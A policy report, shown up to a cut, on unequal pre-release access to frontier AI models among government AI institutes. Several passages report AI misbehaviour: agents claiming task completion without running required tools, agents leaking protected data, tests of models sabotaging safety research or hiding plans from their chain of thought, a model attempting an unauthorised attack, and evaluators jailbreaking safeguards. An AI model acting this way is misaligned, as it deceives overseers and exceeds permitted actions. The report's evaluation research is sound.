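# Host-country leverage and unequal access to frontier AI developers among government AI institutes

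## Government AI institutes, their network and the kinds of access they seek

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models and advise governments on the dangers they find. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, now run or back such a body, and all ten belong to one international network. They are formally equal members, but the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have let the American and British institutes test new models before release. A common explanation is that the developers are based in those two countries and that those two governments have more political influence than the others. Judging this explanation requires knowing what the institutes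 do, who has authority over the developers, and what "access" means, since officials and newspapers use the word for several different arrangements.

### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), an early survey, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The British institute, AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it was CAISI during most of the events covered here. ABC News'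 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

Evaluation is the core of the work. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To learn whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, testers can give it practice networks with known weaknesses and count how many it gets through. They repeat each attempt many times, because the same model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list four sorts of assessment that outside evaluators carry out:

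- dangerous capability assessments, on whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance through weapons development or automated cyberattacks;
- propensity assessments, on whether it tends towards deception, sabotage or other covert behaviour;
- safeguard tests, in which the evaluators try to get round the model's refusals and filters;
- human uplift evaluations, on how much a malicious person could achieve with the model's help.

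AISI assessed 30 models in this general manner between 2023 and 2025.

The simplest reason to test a model before release is that developers can still act on the findings before the public has access. If testers discover a week after launch that a model gives workable help with a dangerous pathogen, people have already had a week to get that help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds two technical reasons. Safeguards on the commercial product can hide how capable the underlying model is, and developers cap the number of queries a customer may send, which can leave an evaluator with too few results for sound statistics. A developer could solve both problems after launch by providing an unfiltered version with no query limit. But evaluators who have to wait for launch usually get the same product as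 everyone else, so the timing and quality of access tend to go together.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) now wants to examine models even earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), written by its staff, says that risks are emerging during development, well before launch. However, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), warns against treating pre-release access as a mark of quality. Many tests are harmless stand-ins for the real danger, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to what people will do with a model in the field. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer may keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

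### Why most institutes need the developer's consent

An institute without regulatory powers must ask developers for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Changing that would take an Act of Parliament. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe outside access in general as "dependent on developer discretion", and cite the American and British tests as examples of deeper access than most evaluators get. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

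Developers benefit from granting access because outside tests help them repair their safeguards and good results reassure customers and officials. RUSI adds that a company that opens its models to the American government early may find it easier to win government contracts. The reasons to refuse are mostly about secrecy. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself, are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and each additional person with deep access raises the risk of a leak. Testing also takes up staff time and can delay a launch.

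A developer that trusts one institute in a network does not necessarily trust the other nine. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies might withhold information from the British or American institute if it shared their secrets too widely. An institute whose access depends on developers' consent therefore has a reason not to share what it learns with other members.

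The European Union is the exception among the ten because its AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body, and the EU's AI Act entitles the office to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. However, RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them.

### The network

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement covers joint work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It commits members to share test results "as appropriate", which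 leaves each free to share nothing, and does not promise access to models. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

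### Where the developers are

The United States is the host country of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, meaning that they have their headquarters there and its government has legal authority over them. The American government used that authority openly in June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary relied on export controls (rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners) to order Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national" (quoted by RUSI). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let the company release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

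Google DeepMind is harder to assign to one host country. The company started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014. British law governs the London company and its staff, while American law governs the parent, which controls DeepMind and sells its models around the world. Both governments treat DeepMind as partly their own. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, counted it among "leading U.S. AI labs" in the announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and Britain's AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with it. Britain is DeepMind's host country by address, but the American government has leverage over it that it would not have over an independent British firm. Britain is clearly not the host of OpenAI or Anthropic, though it can regulate what they do on British soil, as any country can.

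None of the eight members other than the United States and the United Kingdom hosts a developer of this rank. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build general-purpose models, but not the most capable ones. The American companies' nearest rivals are Chinese, and China is outside the network. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Their developers publish the weights, so any institute with enough computing power can download the models and examine them closely without asking permission. However, it cannot examine them before publication, and its findings concern a level of ability that the American companies reached months earlier.

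### Five ways in which access differs

As the open-weight case shows, an institute can have the deepest possible access to a model but get it too late. Access arrangements differ in five important ways, and where an arrangement stands on one is a poor guide to where it stands on the others.

The dispute is mostly about timing. Pre-release access is permission for an outside evaluator to test a model before the developer releases it. Evaluators with this access typically work on checkpoints, snapshots of a model still in development. How long they get matters nearly as much as when they start. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. AISI had about a week, perhaps less, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators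 with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

The meaning of "release" has become less clear. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave roughly 200 organisations a preview of its Mythos model. An institute that tested such a model during the preview would have access before the public but after those organisations, so its access could accurately be called early or late.

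Access also varies in depth. The shallowest level is ordinary use, in which the evaluator types questions and reads answers, as a customer does. At the next level, the developer removes the safeguards. It may switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This matters because a refusal does not show whether a model is unable to explain how to make a nerve agent, or is able to but refuses. Only in the second case could a clever attacker get the answer out of it. The deepest level is access to the internals, meaning the weights and the patterns of activity inside the model as it works.

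Researchers usually divide this range slightly differently, into black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internals) and white-box access (a full view). Charnock and colleagues still class access to a helpful-only model as black-box, because the evaluator sees only its answers. "Black-box" can therefore cover both the access a customer has and access that reveals much more.

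Even a partial view of a model's internals can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of missing it in n independent attempts is 0.999 to the power n, which falls below 5 per cent only when n reaches about 3,000. An evaluator with black-box access needs that many attempts, for this one question, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the answer at least once. With access to log-probabilities (the model's own figures for how likely each next word is), the evaluator can calculate directly how likely the model is to give that answer, using only a handful of queries. This method works only for answers that the evaluator has thought to check. Developers hesitate to share log-probabilities partly because they can also help an outsider to work out the model's size and design.

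The distinction that news reports most often miss is the purpose of access. Evaluators study the model itself to learn how dangerous it is and whether its safeguards hold, while defenders are allowed to use a restricted model to examine their own systems. Anthropic gave defender access to the Mythos preview through its Glasswing programme. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and participants could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. A bank or ministry with this access may make its computers safer, but it will not necessarily learn whether the model helps with biological weapons, which it has not been asked to investigate.

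A government can also learn about a model without having access to it, if another institute tests the model and briefs it on the results. How useful the briefing is depends on what it contains and when it arrives. Thurnherr, who set out what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network, would by default withhold both pre-release access and pre-release test results from the network, sharing them at most with particular trusted allies. Once the model is out, she thinks sharing the results should be decided case by case. Under her scheme, a member that relies on briefings would normally hear about a model only after its release. It would also hear only about the risks that the testing institute had chosen to examine, which might leave out how the safeguards perform in Korean or Swahili.

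The last distinction is legal, between voluntary access, which the developer grants and may withdraw, and access by right, to which a law entitles the evaluator whether or not the developer agrees. Even for voluntary access, the developer's consent may not be enough. In September 2026 the White House asked the developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before AISI's access returned. AISI's access, though voluntary throughout, depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the developers.

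### One model, several headlines

CAISI's May 2026 agreement with Google DeepMind, for example, provides for tests before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI studies, in classified settings, model versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This goes well beyond ordinary use, although it need not include access to the models' internals. CAISI runs the tests itself to evaluate risks to national security. The agreement is voluntary, like the earlier ones it builds on, and no statute obliges Google DeepMind to hand anything over.

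If country X wants to know about the same model, its institute might get the model on launch day, through the same website as everyone else. The operator of its electricity grid might get a restricted version to look for security flaws in its own software. Its ministers might receive a two-page summary of CAISI's findings. Or its regulator might demand the model under a statute and get it months later, after a legal dispute. A newspaper could accurately report any of these as "country X got access", but none would give country X what CAISI has.

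Press coverage in 2026 used the word "access" in at least three senses within five months. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) concerned AISI's evaluation of models before release. Constantin wrote about companies using a preview to find software flaws. The Commerce Department's order covered all use of two models by foreigners.

| | AISI regains "early access" (The Straits Times, October) | Dragos and Cisco keep "access" (Constantin, June) | Foreign nationals lose "all access" (order quoted by RUSI, June) |
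|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release | During a limited preview | After launch |
| Depth | Not specified | Use of the preview version | Any |
| Purpose | Safety testing | Finding and fixing software flaws | Any |
| Who handles the model | AISI | The companies | Every foreign user |
| Basis | Voluntary, after Washington dropped its objection | Voluntary, by Anthropic's choice | Order of the host country's government |

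The mix-up matters for any comparison between countries. Constantin's article also mentions that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access in June. That was a loss for Europe's defenders, but it does not show that the EU's AI Office had been testing Anthropic's models before release, or that it stopped.

### The argument in four steps

Thurnherr gave an early and careful version of the claim about the American and British institutes. Because they share a jurisdiction with frontier developers, she wrote, they have more direct access to information than the rest of the network, and AISI's staff and experience add to the advantage. She also expected that the advantage might not last. Others draw a harder conclusion. They hold that the two governments have host-country leverage, the power to obtain or block access that comes from being a developer's host country, and that this has produced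 a two-tier network, one whose members are formally equal but lastingly divided into those with early access and those without. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The American and British institutes had pre-release access that the other members lacked.
2. They had it because of where the developers are based and because of their governments' political weight.
3. The other members had no substitute for it.

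Therefore the network has two tiers.

If the first and third premises are true, there was a gap between the members, whatever caused it. The second makes the gap look permanent, because companies rarely move their headquarters to another country, whereas an institute that is short only of staff or experience can hire people and learn. But the second premise also combines two causes that can occur separately, as they did in Britain, where AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic even though Britain has no host country's authority over either company. The third premise depends on what counts as a substitute. A member that tests a model thoroughly a month after launch gets its results later but may learn as much. One that relies on a briefing from AISI may get results in time, if the briefing comes early enough, but it has to trust AISI's choice of tests.

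## How the American and British institutes came to test models before release

Britain was the first country to obtain promises of pre-release access, six months before either institute existed. In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let a new government task force test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The task force became AISI that November.

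### An undefined promise

The public version of the promise was weaker. In his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that the three companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A company could keep that promise without giving Britain access to any unreleased models, because priority access might mean only a higher query limit after launch.

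Officials and companies had agreed on the wording but not the technical details, and TIME describes their negotiations over those details as strained. The government first asked for the model weights. The companies refused, partly because giving them to one government would lead many others to ask for the same. Officials soon realized that a chat interface would be enough for the tests they had in mind. They withdrew the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They had decided that good relations with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because AISI could not work without their cooperation.

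If AISI's testers worked on a company's servers, the company's staff could read their questions and perhaps adjust the model so that it passed. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. AISI's testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, so they ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, reasons that a model able to plan advanced experiments with a harmless virus could also plan them with a dangerous one.

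In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a broader agreement under which AISI would test new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Eleven countries, Meta and the three original companies took part, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), so on paper, cooperation on testing was never purely British and American. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the government had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". She also told the committee not to expect an AI bill in that session, so the agreement depended entirely on the companies keeping their word.

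### One model by spring 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not kept their word. According to a summary of the report in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give AISI their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Other company sources worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to launches. Meta's spokesperson made the developer's version of the host-country argument, saying that an American company should have to comply only with American rules.

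It is less clear whether the companies broke a promise. Nobody had published the text of an agreement, and some readers of the newsletter doubted that a firm commitment had ever existed. The most careful reply was that the companies had probably made an informal promise and violated its spirit, but had not broken any specific written commitment. None of the companies that Politico asked for comment seems to have denied making a promise.

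AISI's own statements from these months support Politico's account more than their tone suggests. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to its *Third progress report*. In May it praised the companies' "real engagement" but mentioned testing only one frontier model before deployment. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of that test told TIME about it, and two of them said AISI had found no significant new risks.

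Anthropic changed course soon afterwards. According to its model card for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. The two institutes had signed a partnership in April that covered joint tests and sharing model access, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. In this case the host country's institute learned about an American company's unreleased model from the British. AISI's record with Anthropic was good from then on. When the company withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, but it was at least the second if Politico was right about Claude 3.

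### The American agreements of August 2024

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the American government and the industry. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. This was clearer than Sunak's "early or priority access", since a company could not satisfy it by giving access only after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

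NIST announced no minimum testing period, no required depth of access, no rule for deciding which models count as major and no power to delay a release. Under the published terms, a company could hand over a model a few days before launch, receive a list of problems and launch anyway. In October 2024, President Biden strengthened the American side with a national security memorandum that instructed the institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The companies' participation remained voluntary.

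### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. They had never before published results from parallel pre-release tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes separate tests by each institute in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, then ran each command it proposed inside an isolated virtual computer and returned the output, until the model finished or ran out of steps.

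The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not much more dangerous than models already on the market. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best older model, which solved 35 per cent. On AISI's own challenges, it solved 36 per cent of those at "apprentice" level, against 29 per cent for the best older model. The clearest gain was in general reasoning, where it scored 47 per cent against 35. In biology, it did worse than human experts on most kinds of multiple-choice question, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI did not publish its own biology results.

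The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. AISI, which also had its own jailbreaks, routinely got past the safeguards.

The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyberattacks and software development but not safeguards. OpenAI supplied an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for release. This version had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their software to it. They warn that a better-tuned version might score higher. The American institute gave o1 ten tries at each of the same 40 public challenges. o1 solved 45 per cent of them at least once, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, o1 only equalled the best older model, at 46 per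 cent, and on the easiest level it did worse, scoring 79 per cent to the older model's 90. Experts from the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, read through records of o1's attempts.

Both tests were shallow by evaluators' current standards, since they could have been done with black-box access alone. The institutes say they had access for "a limited period", without giving the number of days, and that more time would have allowed firmer conclusions. Their figures support this. In December they compared the new model with the same four older models they had run for the Sonnet report. The best of these scored 46 per cent on AISI's apprentice-level tasks in December, but none had scored above 36 per cent in November. Since the models had not changed, the ten extra points must have come from how AISI ran, sorted or scored the tasks. That difference is as large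 as most of the gains the institutes reported for the new models.

The institutes gave their initial findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and state in both reports that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release. It is hard to tell whether the findings changed anything, because AISI often does not disclose whether companies have acted on what it found, according to TIME. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

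### More developers and deeper access

AISI's access also became deeper in 2025, though not equally with every company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, play a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The testers could read the full chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. This matters in a test for sabotage because a model may reason its way to a harmful plan without revealing it in the answer.

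Google DeepMind was the only company that had kept its promise by spring 2024, but it attracted more suspicion a year later. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that campaigners feared the company was using a new way of releasing models to escape its commitments, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies. Having its head office in London evidently did not guarantee Google DeepMind good relations with AISI, though it signed a new research memorandum with the institute in December 2025.

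On 5 May 2026 both institutes announced new partners. AISI reached an agreement with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Staff from other parts of the American government may take part in its tests, and a task force of national security specialists from several agencies gives regular feedback.

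In August 2024 the American institute said it wanted to help companies make their models safer, and named AISI as its partner in that work. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements and did not mention Britain. The two institutes continued to work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But the published terms of the agreements no longer gave AISI any part in CAISI's dealings with American developers.

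### Claude Mythos Preview

The British evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest case of early access that other governments did not have. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released it only to its Glasswing partners. AISI published its findings six days later.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack,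 and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could attack small, weakly protected systems once it was inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before those systems. In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten and "Cooling Tower" in three, as ARY News' *Anthropic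 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported.

AISI's account gives no date for the start of its access, but AISI probably got the model before the announcement on 7 April. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic writes that "government organizations" had tested the model and that Anthropic had used their results in its own risk assessment. Anthropic's staff first had general use of an early version on 24 February. If outsiders got the model no earlier than that, AISI had at most six weeks with it before the announcement, and possibly much less.

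AISI was the only public body outside the United States that Anthropic let test the model for safety, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. That excluded the EU's AI Office and the institutes of the other members. CEPA makes a broader claim, calling AISI the only non-American tester of any kind. Anthropic also briefed American and British officials around the time of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, so the British government had information from the company as well as from its own tests.

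UK AISI's own pages list pre-deployment access to leading models among its advantages, together with "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but do not claim that it is the only such institute outside America. The New York Times report says that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These statements may both be true, because AISI works with companies on particular safeguards and has tested the internal monitoring systems of some, which would teach it a lot about their methods without revealing how they train a model. Its access continued after Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before the dispute over Mythos 5.1.

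### Which institutes the records name

Developers sometimes name their government testers. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that the American and British institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, as did METR, a private evaluator. Eighteen months later, the company described its official testers only as "government organizations" in the Mythos Preview system card. For most models, therefore, the names have to come from the institutes, journalists or researchers.

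| Model | Government institutes named as early testers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (early 2024) | AISI | TIME, from unnamed people |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | AISI | Anthropic's model card |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | AISI and the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic and both institutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | AISI and the US AI Safety Institute | Both institutes |
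| GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | CEPA |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI | The Star |

None of these sources names an institute from the other eight members. This is weaker evidence of exclusion than it may seem, because so much testing goes unreported. The American institute does not appear in the named cases after o1, at the end of 2024, but it continued working through the more than 40 evaluations that NIST mentioned in May 2026, most of which have no public report. AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, but TIME could establish only that "at least three" of those tests came before launch. The press did not report the Gemini Ultra test for about a year. In AISI's index of its publications up to October 2026, the only entry that names Mythos 5 is an inquiry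 into why the model attempted an unauthorised attack during an AISI test.

An institute in Tokyo or Singapore could have tested a model early under a confidentiality agreement and left just as little trace. The New York Times report directly rules this out for Mythos Preview. For the other models, the claim that only the American and British institutes had early access rests on the lack of contrary reports and on the other members' statements about their own testing.

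## What the other members could test

South Korea has the clearest record of the eight other members. In August 2026 its Ministry of Science and ICT stated that the Korea AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* adds that the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models. AISI, by contrast, had received OpenAI's latest model before launch and run it on the simulated attack "The Last Ones", which the model completed in two of ten attempts.

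### Forty-two models in sixteen months

The Korean institute evaluated more models than AISI, which assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, but its evaluations must have been much smaller. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026), in ZDNet Korea, reports that they ran from January 2025 to April 2026, which works out to about one model every 12 days. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), also in ZDNet Korea, cites documents obtained by a member of parliament showing that the institute had only six technical evaluators in September 2026. AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

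The institute published its list of the 42 models in May 2026, with little more than their names and the categories of test. Outsiders therefore cannot check how soon after launch each model was tested, or how thorough the tests were. The list ends in April, but the ministry still gave the figure of 42 in August, so it was probably quoting the list and omitting any models tested since.

The more important claim, that no company had ever given the institute a model before launch, does not depend on the list. Three months later, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, came close to confirming it in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Kim said the institute had yet to solve the problem of getting access to models before release. Companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate their models, Kim said, and South Korea would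 have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules while it improved its testing skills. By then the institute or its ministry had signed cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The ministry's statement covers Korean models too, so the institute did not test them before release even though South Korea is their developers' host country. According to Kim's interview, however, the institute has evaluated safety for a government programme to build Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), and it took part in checks before the company Kakao and the National Assembly started using AI. Such a check happens before one organisation starts using a system, but the underlying model may already have been on the market for months. These checks are still the closest thing to early testing in the Korean record, and they involved only domestic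 organisations.

The Korean institute tests models that the public already has, but it looks for the same dangers as AISI, so a narrower mission does not explain its late start on each model. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight, among the risks the institute intends to evaluate. Money Today also mentions evaluations of offensive cyber abilities.

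South Korea's institute has published few results. The first, in December 2025, was an evaluation of Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models have public weights.

In June 2026 the Korean institute published a more detailed report, on a joint test with Singapore's institute. They had examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks still looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected. Some also reported finishing a task without having run the tool it required. The report calls the models A, B and C. Kim told 이 that the institute would in future publish as much as possible unless the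 company refused, and that it might hide some models' names if companies asked. So developers have some influence over what the institute publishes, even about models already on sale.

Testing after release can still produce information that AISI's early tests do not. Kim pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a good score abroad may not hold for Korean users.

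### Japan's guides and tools

The Japanese institute seems not to have evaluated any frontier model, before or after release, by spring 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, describes a year spent mostly on guides, standards and software. The institute revised its guides to evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool, with source code and test data, so that Japanese businesses could check their own AI systems. It also took part in the network's joint testing exercises, which were meant to improve the members' methods.

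The report is detailed enough to mention a YouTube video about the institute's work on robots, so it would probably have mentioned any frontier testing that wasn't confidential. The institute's plans also suggest that such testing had not begun. Five months after signing a memorandum with Anthropic, it wrote that it would "start building an evaluation environment" for independent tests of AI, which would lead to evaluations of how people might misuse frontier models. It observed that the American and British institutes were evaluating models together with companies, and concluded that Japan "needs to explore cooperation to conduct AI safety assessments".

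By summer the Japanese institute was reorganising for this work. The March report lists six teams, none named for evaluation, but the organisation chart in a 1 July overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) includes an "Evaluation & Research Team". The overview's list of activities and publications still contains no test of a particular model.

In November Japan planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Japanese defenders could use this data to identify which programs to repair, but it would not give them access to a model.

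### Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya

It is unclear whether any of these five has tested a frontier model before release. Singapore's testing is the most visible. Besides the joint test with South Korea, it runs an international red-teaming challenge, and its institute's website hosts detailed reports on two of the network's joint exercises. France set up its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 to evaluate AI and study its safety. Japan's institute exchanged views with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, France and Kenya during the year to March 2026, but its report does not describe their testing.

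The Korean ministry made a broader claim, telling Money Today that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never evaluated a commercial model and published the results. It did not mention Kenya. Even if this is true, it does not show that these members lacked access to models, because an institute can test a model without publishing the results, as AISI did with Gemini Ultra.

There are also reasons to doubt the ministry's survey. It listed only two published evaluations for Britain, both joint projects with the United States, although AISI had published its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It listed none for Singapore, although Singapore's institute had worked on the agent test that the Korean institute published in June. The ministry may not have counted tests with anonymous models. But since the survey missed a widely reported British evaluation,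 it could easily have missed a Canadian or Australian one.

### Europe without Mythos Preview

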